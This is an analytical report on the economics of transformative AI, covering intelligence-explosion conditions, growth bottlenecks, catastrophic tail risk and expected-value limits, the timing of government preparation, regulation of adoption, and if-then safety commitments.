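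*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) examines whether AI research itself meets the condition. Self-sustaining acceleration needs two kinds of progress, in which AI learns to do a larger share of research tasks and also does more research with the same computing power. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks it can't do limit overall progress. If it only learns new tasks, a fixed amount of computing power has to be spread across more and more of them.

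He estimates the ratio for learning new tasks at 3.45 (95% range 0.60 to 8.22), well above the required 1. His estimate for efficiency is only 1.07 (95% range 0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the published evidence, both ratios were above 1 in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and describe past AI development. In his model, he also assumes there is always enough computing power for training and experiments.

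### Which limits lower the total and which only delay it

The need to build **factories and robots** would mainly delay growth. In a review of growth models, Trammell and Korinek find that growth would rise dramatically if machines could do all the work of making more machines, even without automated research. Automated research alone might not have that effect. The growth rate would then depend on how much a society invests. In Jones and Tonetti's starting figures, a dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year and loses 5% of its value. If machines did all the work but got no better, investing 30% of output would give growth of 0.30 × 0.40 − 0.05 = 7% a year. Growth of 27% would require investing 80%, and growth of 100% would be impossible. Growth could be faster if the machines improved.

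Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, expect computing hardware and robots to become the main bottleneck once AI can do all essential cognitive work. The share of income going to their owners would then rise towards 100%.

**Energy** would eventually limit growth, but only once the economy was far larger than it is today. The world uses about 20 terawatts, and the Earth receives roughly 170,000 from the sun. With no improvement in efficiency, an economy 11 times as large would need 220 terawatts, about 0.1% of that sunlight, and an economy 1,024 times as large would need 12%. Long before then, the time needed to build power stations and grids would slow growth. Land and minerals could also hold back particular industries, although cheaper research should help find substitutes.

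Experiments delay growth, because a drug trial that follows patients for five years takes five years however capable its designers are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that feedback in AI research might weaken over time because of a shortage of human labour, computing power for experiments, or data. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* says that more researchers help only if they can divide the work, do it at the same time and combine the results, but concludes that automated research would probably still lead to an explosion.

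**Laws** can delay growth or limit it permanently. A three-year safety review delays a product by three years. A permanent rule that only a person may teach a class or decide a court case keeps those tasks from ever being automated. If such tasks made up 5% of the economy and everyone else moved into them, output could rise at most 400 times with σ = 0.5, or 72 times with σ = 0.3. If nobody moved, the limits would be 20 times and 3.6 times. Once output reached the limit, growth would fall to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti assume is 0.5% a year.

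**Demand** lowers the eventual total when people want a person to do the work. Jones and Tonetti suggest that people may keep some jobs for decades, such as playing professional sport and running a kindergarten. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) mentions human attention and positional goods, which are valuable because others can't have them. AI can't give everyone the best view in the city, for example. But buyers could change their minds about wanting human teachers, so this limit is less fixed than energy.

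### Whether ten industrial revolutions is a ceiling

We can use the bottleneck and investment calculations to test the three readings of Hassabis's phrase. The first two columns of percentages show what share of the economy's work would have to become free to reach the level each reading implies, if displaced workers moved to the remaining work. The last column shows what share of its output a fully automated economy would have to invest to reach that level in ten years with today's machines.

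| Reading | Free work needed, σ = 0.5 | Free work needed, σ = 0.3 | Investment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One doubling (2 times) | 29% | 38% | 30% |
| Ten times the percentage gain (11 times) | 70% | 81% | 80% |
| Ten doublings (1,024 times) | 97% | 99% | Over 100% |

None of this supports treating ten industrial revolutions, read as 11 times today's output, as a ceiling. The limit set by bottlenecks could be well below that or far above it, depending on how much work only people can do. If machines can eventually do everything, bottlenecks set no limit. The energy limit is much higher than 11 times today's output.

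The case for limits on speed is better. Ten doublings in a decade would require machines that produce several times as much per dollar as today's, and most of the economy would have to invest in them from the start. Human-level AI without capable robots would cover only about a third of GDP, enough for one doubling at most on the figures above. More than one doubling within a decade would require rapid progress in robotics, much faster research, or both.

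### The numbers that would settle it

The most useful number for the wider economy is the share of remaining human work that machines take over each year. In a rough version of Jones and Tonetti's model, growth eventually explodes if this rate exceeds about 1.75%. They estimate that the share of tasks people do fell from 67% in 1950 to 19% in 2023, or about 1.7% a year, which is almost exactly at the threshold. Small errors matter a great deal here. For example, their feedback index, which must exceed 1 for growth to explode, is 0.95 for American business. That implies eventual growth of 19% a year, while an index of 0.90 would imply 9%.

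A statistics office could measure this rate more reliably than ChatGPT can, by giving firms the same list of tasks every year and asking which ones people still do. It could also track how the share of spending on automated tasks changes as those tasks get cheaper, which would help estimate σ. AI companies could contribute too. Tadepalli notes that Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task and rated how automated each one is, but has published only the totals.

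For AI research, the number to measure is how quickly AI becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year and research staff by about 2.4, which is why his ratio is close to 1. Existing estimates of efficiency growth differ by a factor of ten, and his preferred one relies on the prices of a few freely available models. Learning the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs in his model. An explosion occurs in none of the cases in the slowest fifth of efficiency growth, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

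In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) proposes measuring how much extra intelligence speeds up each field of science. This would help show whether progress in software carries over to medicine or energy, where experiments take longer.

The share of work that machines can never do determines whether there is a ceiling, but this share is much harder to measure. In Jones and Tonetti's slower projection, an economy that eventually automates everything and one that always needs people for 3% of tasks follow indistinguishable paths for the next 75 years.

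## How an upper limit on impact changes a decision

It could take decades to learn whether there is work that machines can never do, so the finance ministry can't wait for proof of a ceiling on growth before deciding how large a change to plan for. But it can check whether assuming a different ceiling would change what it should do.

### The probability that justifies preparing

The ministry's break-even rule is to prepare if the chance of the event is greater than C ÷ L, where C is the cost of preparing and L is the loss that preparation would avoid. For the income-support system, the threshold is 2 ÷ 20, or 10%.

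The probability needed to justify the system falls as the imagined loss grows. It is 1% if the system would save 200 billion, 0.1% at 2,000 billion, and one in a million at 2 million billion. Nobody can tell whether the chance of an unprecedented disaster is one in a million or one in a billion, so an adviser who is free to imagine ever larger losses can justify almost any expense.

The calculation counts only the harm the payment system can avoid. If the system can relieve at most 20 billion of hardship, its required probability stays at 10% even if the whole disaster costs 2,000 billion.

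*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009), a short dialogue, takes the rule to its extreme. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger can and will do so at one in 10 quadrillion. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal therefore expects to gain 100 happy days and lose one, so he hands over the wallet. Every quantity in the story is finite, but the mugger succeeds because Pascal values each extra day as much as the last, with no upper limit.

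Pascal gives a better answer earlier in the dialogue. He puts the chance that the mugger will keep a promise to repay ten times the money at one in 1,000. When the mugger then offers 2,000 times the money, Pascal says he would put the chance of receiving that much far lower. If the probability falls faster than the promise grows, a bigger promise is worth less. Pascal loses the argument only after he assigns the same probability to every promise, however extravagant.

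In a sequel, *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. An official whose plan depends on a one-in-a-million chance could likewise ask whether her estimate is more likely than that to be wrong. She could also ask whether the plan is about as likely to cause an equally large disaster, which might cancel out the expected benefit. These replies are harder to use against the mugger in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, who relies on plausible facts about humanity's long-term future instead of magic.

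### When the cut-off matters

Pascal's better answer depends on how quickly the probability falls as the stakes rise. Suppose AI causes a transformation at least as large as the industrial revolution, and let X be its size measured in industrial revolutions. Suppose also that the chance of X exceeding any size x, for x of at least 1, is x^(−a). A small a gives a heavy tail, meaning very large changes remain fairly likely.

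Now suppose a planner sets an upper limit M and treats every larger change as if its size were M. The average size is then

1 + ∫ x^(−a) dx, with the integral running from x = 1 to x = M.

| a | Chance that X exceeds 10 | Average, M = 10 | Average, M = 100 | Average, M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.9 | 1.99 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10% | 3.3 | 5.6 | 7.9 |
| 0.5 | 32% | 5.3 | 19 | 62 |

When a = 2, each tenfold rise in the limit adds a tenth as much to the average as the previous rise, so almost any limit gives a similar average. When a = 1, every tenfold rise adds 2.3. When a = 0.5, each rise adds about three times as much as the previous one, so the average depends almost entirely on the limit the planner chooses.

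Suppose the ministry sees a 20% chance of a transformation and is considering a measure that costs 0.8 billion and saves 1 billion for each unit of X. With a = 2, the expected saving never exceeds 0.4 billion, so the measure isn't worth buying at any limit. With a = 1, the expected saving is 0.66 billion at a limit of 10 and 1.12 billion at a limit of 100, so the measure is worth buying at the higher limit but not at the lower one. With a = 0.5, the measure is worth buying at all three limits, but the most the ministry should spend on it rises from about 1 billion at the lowest limit to about 12 billion at the highest.

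The ministry can roughly estimate *a* by asking its advisers how likely AI is to cause a change at least ten times as large as the industrial revolution, if it causes one at least as large. An answer of 1% corresponds to *a* = 2, 10% to *a* = 1, and about a third to *a* = 0.5. The formula then applies the same probability to every further factor of ten, which can't be right at every scale if energy or anything else eventually limits growth.

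Planners should also say whether they cap scenarios above the limit or delete them. With a = 1 and a limit of 10, the average is 3.3 if they cap those scenarios and 2.6 if they delete them and rescale the remaining probabilities.

### The dismal theorem and Nordhaus's reply

Economists have debated this problem mainly in connection with climate change. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) started from 22 studies of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled. After allowing for gases that thawing soils might release, Weitzman put the chance of eventual warming above 10°C at about 5%, and above 20°C at about 1%. He called these figures "unbelievably crude" and argued that nobody could produce precise ones.

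His dismal theorem explains why the crudeness matters:

1. Analysts don't know how widely outcomes can vary, and have to estimate this from a limited number of past observations.
2. Allowing for that uncertainty makes the tail fatter. A bell curve, for example, becomes a Student-t distribution, which looks almost the same in the middle but gives extreme outcomes far more probability.
3. A further loss hurts more when people are already poor. As the scale of a disaster increases, its probability shrinks like a power of the scale, but the harm from losing one more unit of consumption grows exponentially.
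4. The harm therefore outruns the probability. In the limit, society should give up an unlimited amount today to secure one more unit of consumption in the future.

More data doesn't remove the result as long as the amount is finite, since by definition there are few observations of extreme events.

Weitzman avoided the infinite result by assuming that society puts a finite value on its own survival, which sets a floor under consumption. Estimates of the value of one person's life come to roughly 100 times yearly consumption per head, and he thought the figure for civilisation was presumably much higher. He calculated that if survival is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption, people should give up about 83% of their consumption to remove a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. His formulas give 33% for a value of 100 times and 98% for 10,000 times. The answer is now finite, but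 it depends on a value that nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), Weitzman answered that modellers could easily remove the infinity, but their results would then depend on obscure details of how they removed it. He pointed out that many formulas for climate damage give similar estimates for small temperature rises but enormously different estimates for large ones. The ministry would have the same difficulty if it used data from recessions, in which unemployment rose by a few percentage points, to estimate the harm from half the workforce losing their jobs.

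In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) suggested a way to check whether extreme cases matter. Suppose a city plans only for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year, and therefore bans building within 100 metres of a fault. Its planners then repeat the analysis with the cutoff lowered to 0.1%, then 0.01%, and so on. If the distance stays near 100 metres, they can ignore the rarer earthquakes. If it levels off slowly, the rare cases matter, but the city can still find a best policy. If it keeps growing, to 200 metres, then 400, then 1,000, there is no best policy. Nordhaus calls this last case, which is the case the dismal theorem covers, strong tail dominance.

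Nordhaus also showed that a fat tail alone doesn't make the expected harm infinite. In his simplified version, the probability of consumption falling to a very low level c shrinks like c^k, and α measures how strongly people dislike risk. The expected harm is finite if α is less than k + 2. For example, it is finite with α = 2.5 and k = 1.5, but not with α = 3.5 and k = 1. In historical collapses in consumption, he found a tail that didn't seem fat enough for the theorem to apply.

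Nordhaus also objected to the assumption about harm. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance that it hits, and no real society behaves that way. Weitzman's floor already avoids that conclusion. Nordhaus's other objection, that the theorem includes no policies, is more useful to a planner. If no policy could prevent the worst asteroid strikes, those strikes shouldn't affect the choice between policies.

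The two economists continued the debate in a 2011 symposium, where Weitzman (2011) stood by his basic ideas but was much less committed to his particular formulation of them. For AI, Weitzman's argument about evidence is stronger, because we can learn little from historical collapses about a technology that can do most cognitive work. Nordhaus is right that a ministry should ask what each measure could prevent, but his objection doesn't justify governments ignoring the worst cases if some measures might prevent them.

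### Why a thousandfold gain isn't worth a thousand times as much

Weitzman's third step also applies to gains. If a lost pound hurts a poor person more than a rich one, each extra pound does less good as people get richer. Economists describe this with a *utility function*, which converts consumption into a measure of how well off someone is. One common choice is the logarithm of consumption, so that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The logarithm is the γ = 1 case of a family of utility functions in which γ sets how quickly the value of extra consumption falls. With γ = 2, utility is a constant minus 1 ÷ consumption, so it can never exceed that constant.

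The table applies both functions to the three readings of "10 times the industrial revolution". It treats output per head as consumption and sets the value of one doubling to 1.

| Output per head | Value with logarithmic utility | Value with γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1 |
| 11 times | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,024 times | 10 | 2.0 |

With γ = 2, even an infinite increase in output would be worth only twice as much as one doubling. A planner weighing AI's benefits therefore doesn't need to settle whether output might rise tenfold or a thousandfold.

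The upper limit also matters less when additional output has diminishing value. Suppose X is the multiple by which output rises, and its distribution has the heaviest tail in the earlier table (a = 0.5). Raising the limit from 10 to 1,000 increases the average of X from 5.3 to 62. The average logarithm of X, which reflects diminishing value, increases only from 1.4 to 1.9, and would be 2 with no limit.

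For losses, the effect is reversed. With γ = 2, losing 90% of one's income does nine times as much harm as infinite wealth would do good. This asymmetry is why a limit on losses can determine the decision, even though an upper limit on gains may be harmless.

### Growth against the risk of extinction

The economist Charles Jones, who co-authored the weak-links estimates, applies this reasoning to AI in *The AI Dilemma* (2024), which asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. The figures here come from the simple model in his 2023 working paper, *The A.I. Dilemma*.

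In the model, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a fixed chance of human extinction. Jones takes the value of a year of life in the United States to be about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption of about $40,000. If the chance of extinction is 1% a year, running the AI for one more year costs 0.01 × 6 = 6% of a year's consumption and gains 10%, so it is worth doing. As people get richer, the value they place on a year of life rises relative to their yearly consumption. Society should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth 10 times yearly consumption, because the cost then equals the gain.

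| Utility function | Years of AI use | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, society should accept a one in three chance of ending human existence in exchange for incomes 55 times as high. With γ = 2, it should stop using the AI once incomes have risen 57%. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the first year brings a loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so society should stop at once under all three utility functions. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off. In the model, society can choose only how long to use the AI, and can't spend time or money on making it safer.

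The size of the population and the length of the future cancel out in his equation, because the people who would benefit from growth are the same ones who would lose by extinction. Income doesn't cancel out, so a rich country and a poor one could disagree about AI even if they believed the same facts. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own yearly consumption, and would accept a yearly extinction risk of up to 4% for growth of 10%. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept less than 0.8%.

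His utility functions can also show whether an upper limit on growth matters. Suppose society faces a single gamble between extinction and an immediate, permanent rise in consumption. The next table gives the largest chance of extinction society should accept.

| Rise in consumption | Logarithmic | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10% | 8% | 6% |
| 11 times | 29% | 13% | 8% |
| 1,024 times | 54% | 14% | 8% |
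| Unlimited | Nearly 100% | 14% | 8% |

With γ = 2 or 3, raising the limit from 11 times to infinity barely changes the answer, but with logarithmic utility, the same change makes a fairly cautious society willing to accept almost certain extinction. Many people would take that as a reason to reject logarithmic utility for such gambles.

Longer lives are an exception to Jones's caution. If AI reduces deaths from disease, people gain extra years of life, and this benefit isn't limited by the falling value of extra consumption. In the simplest case, with no discounting, doubling everyone's remaining years would justify up to a 50% chance of extinction even if nobody became richer. A planner who measures AI's benefits only in output would miss this and could be too cautious.

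### What an economic limit leaves out

A ministry that plans for changes "up to ten industrial revolutions" has set an upper limit on the gains in output it plans for. That limit doesn't cover extinction, losing control of AI systems, or a small group using them to seize power.

Output is a poor scale for comparing futures that include extinction. O'Neill and colleagues put five published futures on one chart of world output per head, from modest growth to an intelligence explosion and human extinction. Output cannot fall by more than 100%, so extinction looks no larger than a doubling. An official who maximised expected output would accept a 90% chance of extinction for a 10% chance of output rising to 11 times today's level, because 0.10 × 11 = 1.1, slightly more than today's level of 1. If the upper limit on output were 1,024 times today's level, the same official would accept a 99.9%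 chance of extinction for a 0.1% chance of reaching that limit.

A seizure of power might not reduce output. Whoever controlled the AI could run a fast-growing economy in which nobody else had any say, and by the ministry's figures this would be a success. Ruan argues that some losses are "non-compensatory" beyond a critical threshold, meaning gains elsewhere can't make up for them. A permanent loss of political freedom is a strong candidate for this kind of loss.

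Excluding the scenarios with the largest economic impact can also accidentally exclude the most dangerous ones. Jones notes that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the same cases where it could raise living standards most. A ministry that drops an explosive-growth scenario because the growth figure looks absurd may also stop preparing for the loss of control that would come with it.

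These risks also aren't a case of Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny probability of an enormous outcome drives the decision. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of computer scientists put the chance of catastrophic outcomes such as human extinction at 10% or more, although about two thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad. Those estimates may be badly wrong, but they are far higher than the one in 10 quadrillion used in Pascal's mugging.

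People usually defend an economic limit by saying that catastrophe needs a separate analysis. This is reasonable for the income-support system, because it wouldn't stop anyone from losing control of an AI system and the finance ministry isn't the right body to study that danger. But the defence holds only if another part of government is studying the danger and has the power to act on its findings.

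Analyzing the two kinds of outcome separately fails when one decision affects both. The earlier rule that slows AI adoption costs 15 billion in lost output and saves 20 billion if mass job losses come. At a 15% chance of job losses, it loses 12 billion on average, so the finance ministry would reject it. Suppose a safety agency values avoiding a catastrophe at 50,000 billion and thinks the rule would cut the chance of one by 0.1 percentage points. That benefit is worth 50 billion, so the agency would approve the rule. If the cut were only 0.01 points, the benefit would be 5 billion, which is less than the 12 billion loss, and the rule wouldn't be worth adopting. The ministry and the agency can each do their own analysis, but a cabinet has to combine them before it decides.

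### The tenfold test

Any ministry can adapt Nordhaus's earthquake check to test its own limit by raising the limit tenfold and recalculating. Officials can keep the limit for convenience if the best action stays the same, but they have to justify it if the action changes.

The ministry needs to give each larger scenario its own probability. Otherwise, it would repeat Pascal's mistake of giving every promise the same chance. In this example, the chance of mass job losses is still 15%, but one in ten such cases would be ten times as costly as the rest, one in ten of those would be ten times as costly again, and so on. The ministry's basic system can still save at most 20 billion, while a larger scheme costing 4 billion can prevent the whole loss.

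| Largest loss in the plan | Average gain from the basic system | Average gain from the larger scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 1 billion | −1 billion |
| 200 billion | 1 billion | 1.7 billion |
| 2,000 billion | 1 billion | 4.4 billion |

A limit of 20 billion fails the test, because at 200 billion the ministry should switch to the larger scheme. A limit of 200 billion passes, since the larger scheme is still the better choice at 2,000 billion.

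To keep the limit of 20 billion, officials would have to show that a larger loss is impossible or much less likely than one in ten, or that the larger scheme couldn't prevent it. The country's wage bill might help show that a larger loss is impossible. For example, if everyone in the affected occupations together earned only 30 billion a year and the scheme would run for one year, lost wages couldn't reach 200 billion.

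A test of a plan for catastrophe should vary the value placed on survival. Multiplying output by ten won't test the plan, because output can't fall below zero. In Weitzman's example, raising the value of survival from 100 to 1,000 times consumption increases the acceptable sacrifice from 33% to 83%, so a government using that calculation would have to defend the value it chose.

For some decisions, the best action may keep changing each time the limit is raised, so the expected-value answer depends on the limit chosen. The government then has to set its budget on other grounds, such as what it spends on comparable dangers, and admit that the calculation didn't produce the figure.

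## When to act and what to do first

Once the finance ministry has decided how large a change to plan for, it has to decide when to start spending. If it waits a year, it will know more about AI but have a year less to prepare.

### The value of waiting

In separate 1974 papers, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and Claude Henry, introduced a way to value the chance to learn before making an irreversible decision. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains it with the example of a forest that a government could keep or clear for farming. Officials know roughly what the crops would be worth but not what the forest is worth, because it may contain valuable genetic information that nobody has looked for yet.

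Suppose, with invented figures, that the forest has a 40% chance of containing something worth 200 and is otherwise worth nothing. Clearing it now is worth 100. Clearing it in ten years is worth only 70, because farmers miss ten years of harvests. Officials who must decide today compare 100 with 0.4 × 200 = 80 and clear the forest. But if biologists can survey it within ten years, officials can wait until then and clear it only if the survey finds nothing. That plan is worth 0.4 × 200 + 0.6 × 70 = 122. The extra 22 is the *quasi-option value*, the expected gain from deciding later with better information.

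Waiting isn't always right. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) shows that officials who ignore the chance to learn will undervalue keeping the forest, but that clearing it at once can still be the better choice. In the example, clearing now would be better if it were worth more than 122.

Waiting has no such value if officials can easily undo a decision, since they can act now and correct a mistake later. It also has none if no useful information will arrive. And waiting may itself do irreversible harm, as the OECD chapter points out about climate change. A government that delays cutting emissions avoids spending money it couldn't recover, but it also allows warming that it can't reverse.

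Sometimes people can learn only by acting. Fisher and Hanemann mention that oil companies off the California coast have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to be worth extracting. In such cases, the value of information is a reason to act.

### Building now or waiting for a warning

The ministry could waste money by acting too early or run out of time by acting too late. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the ministry thinks a large change has a 30% chance of coming, and that a five-year preparation programme would cost 10 billion and save 50 billion if it came. If the change is at least five years away, starting now brings an expected gain of 0.3 × 50 − 10 = 5 billion.

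The ministry could instead wait for a clear warning and then pay in full. Assume that each year of work finished before the change secures a fifth of the saving. With w years of warning, up to five, the ministry saves 10w billion and spends 10 billion, but only if the change is coming. The expected gain is

0.3 × (10w − 10) = 3w − 3.

With two years of warning, waiting yields 3 billion, which is worse than starting now. With five years, it yields 12 billion, which is much better, because the ministry gets the whole saving and spends nothing in the 70% of cases where no large change comes. Waiting is better than starting now if the warning is longer than about 2.7 years.

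The more likely the change is, the more warning is needed for waiting to be better than starting now. If the probability is p, the warning must be longer than 6 − 1/p years, which is one year at a probability of 20%, four years at 50% and almost five at 80%. A minister who thinks a large change is nearly certain therefore gains little by waiting for confirmation.

In practice, warnings can also be false. Suppose the signal appears in half of the cases where no large change follows. The ministry then has a 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% chance of wasting 10 billion, which lowers the value of waiting by 3.5 billion. It now needs about 3.8 years of warning. An early signal with this many false alarms can still be better than a late one with none. With four years of warning, the early signal is worth 5.5 billion, while a perfectly reliable one two years ahead is worth 3 billion.

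An early date doesn't necessarily strengthen the case for starting now. If a third of the 30% probability is for a change in three years' time, the programme will be only three-fifths complete if that change happens. The gain from starting now then drops from 5 billion to 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 30 − 10 = 3 billion, and two years of warning are enough to make waiting just as good.

The ministry has to estimate the warning time as carefully as the probability. If officials treat the arrival of human-level AI as their warning, the adviser who sees a 50% chance of mass job losses would expect about two years' notice, and the one who sees a 5% chance would expect thirty years.

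Officials can carry out the programme in stages. Suppose the design, legislation and records would cost 2 billion, and the remaining 8 billion of work would take only two years. The ministry could do the preliminary work now and build when the warning comes.

| Policy | Expected gain, first adviser (50%, two years' warning) | Expected gain, second adviser (5%, at least five years' warning) |
|---|---|---|
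| Build everything now | 15 billion | −7.5 billion |
| Wait, then build | 5 billion | 2 billion |
| Design now, build on warning | 19 billion | 0.1 billion |

Designing now is far better than building now under both advisers' assumptions. Waiting is better than designing now only under the second adviser's assumptions, and by less than 2 billion. If the advisers are given equal weight, designing now is worth about 9.6 billion, compared with 3.75 billion for building now and 3.5 billion for waiting.

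Early spending helps only if it shortens the lead time. Legislation is a good candidate for it. The EU's AI Act took over three years to pass, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance*, and a ministry that starts drafting when the warning comes could run out of time before its bill gets through parliament. Buying computers early makes less sense, because suppliers can deliver them in months and they would be out of date by the time anyone needed them.

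### Limiting the use of AI while learning about harm

Governments also have to decide how fast to let people adopt AI. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which every industry starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. If it does, each industry using it suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become, and some industries can't switch back. Schools, for example, might be unable to remove language models even after it became clear that students were learning less.

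Society learns as time passes. If μ is the current estimate of the chance that a disaster lies ahead, each year without one lowers μ. An industry should switch when

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × loss.

Here λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would strike if there is going to be one, and η is the chance that the industry couldn't switch back. The loss is the lasting damage from being stuck with the new technology, including the old technology's lost output. Waiting is worthwhile because switching early risks that loss for a small gain, and the industry will know more and gain more if it switches later.

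In their example, Acemoglu and Lensman set the initial chance of disaster at 20% and the average time until it happens at 20 years. Half of the industries using the new technology can't switch back, and the damage ranges from one to five times an industry's output. Output grows by 2% a year with the old technology and by 2.6% or 3.8% with the new one. The table shows the results of their formula for these figures.

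| Years without a disaster | Chance that one lies ahead | Industries that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Industries that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | None | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | All | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | All | All |

A more capable technology should spread more slowly, though it should start slightly earlier. It should spread more slowly because it does more damage if it goes wrong, and because when growth is high, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses only a small part of it.

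These long delays depend on the assumptions. The example starts with the two technologies equally good, so an industry that switches at once takes a risk and gains nothing. If the new technology began 50% better, then by the same formula 12% of industries would switch immediately, and in the 2.6% case all of them would switch within about 29 years instead of a little over 40. The model also works only if growth stays below the discount rate, which is 4% here, so it can't describe even the mildest reading of "10 times the industrial revolution", which is growth of 7% a year.

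The main result also assumes that, in every industry, the damage after a disaster is at least as large as the technology's output. Where the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner, though still gradually. Acemoglu and Lensman add that if regulators could prevent misuse directly, faster adoption might be best. They call the work a first attempt and urge caution in interpreting it.

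In this model, unregulated firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. For example, a social media company might profit from AI disinformation that harms democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing the use of the technology, or keeping it out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough. Such a limit reverses the ministry's approach to spending, because the restriction comes first and is lifted when there is good evidence that the risk has fallen.

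The assumption most open to dispute is that society learns about AI's harms just as quickly no matter how few industries use AI. In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) finds that if people learn about harms by using AI, faster adoption is generally better. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his argument, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use.

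He is probably right about those examples, but it matters how much use is needed to learn about them. Fisher and Hanemann made this point about development in general. If a few exploratory wells reveal whether there is oil, the case for learning by acting justifies drilling those wells, not developing a whole oilfield. A trial in 50 schools could show whether AI tutors harm learning without putting them in every classroom. But the ministry would learn less about mass unemployment from a trial in 50 firms, because people who lose their jobs in a small trial can find work at other firms. When a single failure could be irreversible, such as losing control of an AI system, testing before release is a much better way to learn than widespread use.

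### What a trigger has to specify

A government that intends to learn first and act later should say in advance what would make it act. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* recommends that governments regulate new technologies adaptively by default, revising the rules as evidence arrives. Its reasons include that regulators know little at the start and that the technology changes often.

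A promise to "review the policy as AI develops" isn't enough, because ministers can always decide that the evidence is still unclear. A useful trigger names an indicator, a threshold, a measure and the person or body that decides. The ministry might adopt these three, with thresholds invented for illustration:

| Indicator | Threshold | Measure | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's results on a fixed sample of real office work | Does 80% of it as well as staff, at lower cost | Start building the payment system | Finance minister, within 30 days |
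| Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI | Falls 5% in a year while other employment holds steady | Open interim payments | Nobody; the law makes it automatic |
| Share of people aged 25 to 54 in the labour force | Falls two points in two years | Fund a larger scheme | Parliament |

The office-work test gives the longest warning but also the most false alarms, since firms may take years to use what AI can do. Because it comes so early, it should trigger the measure that takes longest to prepare. Employment figures are much better evidence of harm, but they change only after people have lost their jobs, so they suit a payment that can begin within weeks. The last indicator counts people who have stopped looking for work, whom the unemployment rate leaves out.

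Each threshold has to be larger than the indicator's ordinary movements. If employment in the exposed occupations often falls by 2% in a year for reasons unrelated to AI, a 2% threshold would trigger the payments even when AI had no effect. Officials also have to fix the list of occupations and the sample of tasks in advance, because otherwise a minister who didn't want to pay could change the list.

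Automatic measures are faster and harder to block, but a mistake in the data can also trigger them. That risk is acceptable for a temporary payment, which the government can stop. For an expensive scheme that would be hard to withdraw, the trigger should only require parliament to vote by a certain date.

### Commitments that can be withdrawn

AI companies have used triggers for their own safety rules since 2023. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea that year, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In an if-then commitment, a developer commits to having certain protections in place if its AI model has a certain ability, and to delaying deployment or development if those protections aren't ready.

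His main example concerns chemical and biological weapons. The trigger is a model whose advice could give someone without deep expertise a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. In a footnote, he imagines a person with a college education, about $50,000 and six months. The developer may then release the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and must store the model so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A company that can't meet both requirements shouldn't keep the model at all.

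Nobody can test this threshold directly, because that would mean asking volunteers to make and release a weapon. Researchers could give people harmless laboratory tasks of similar difficulty, with and without the model's help, but this is slow and expensive. More often, they ask the model questions about chemistry and biology. A poor score suggests that the model is well short of the threshold, but a good score doesn't show that the model has reached it. Karnofsky therefore recommends starting the protections when a model appears to be getting close.

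These commitments appeal to people who disagree about when dangerous AI will arrive. Someone who expects it next year can expect strong protections next year, while someone who expects it in 30 years can accept the same text because it requires little beyond the tests until then. By December 2024, Karnofsky (2024) was describing significant interest from governments as well as industry.

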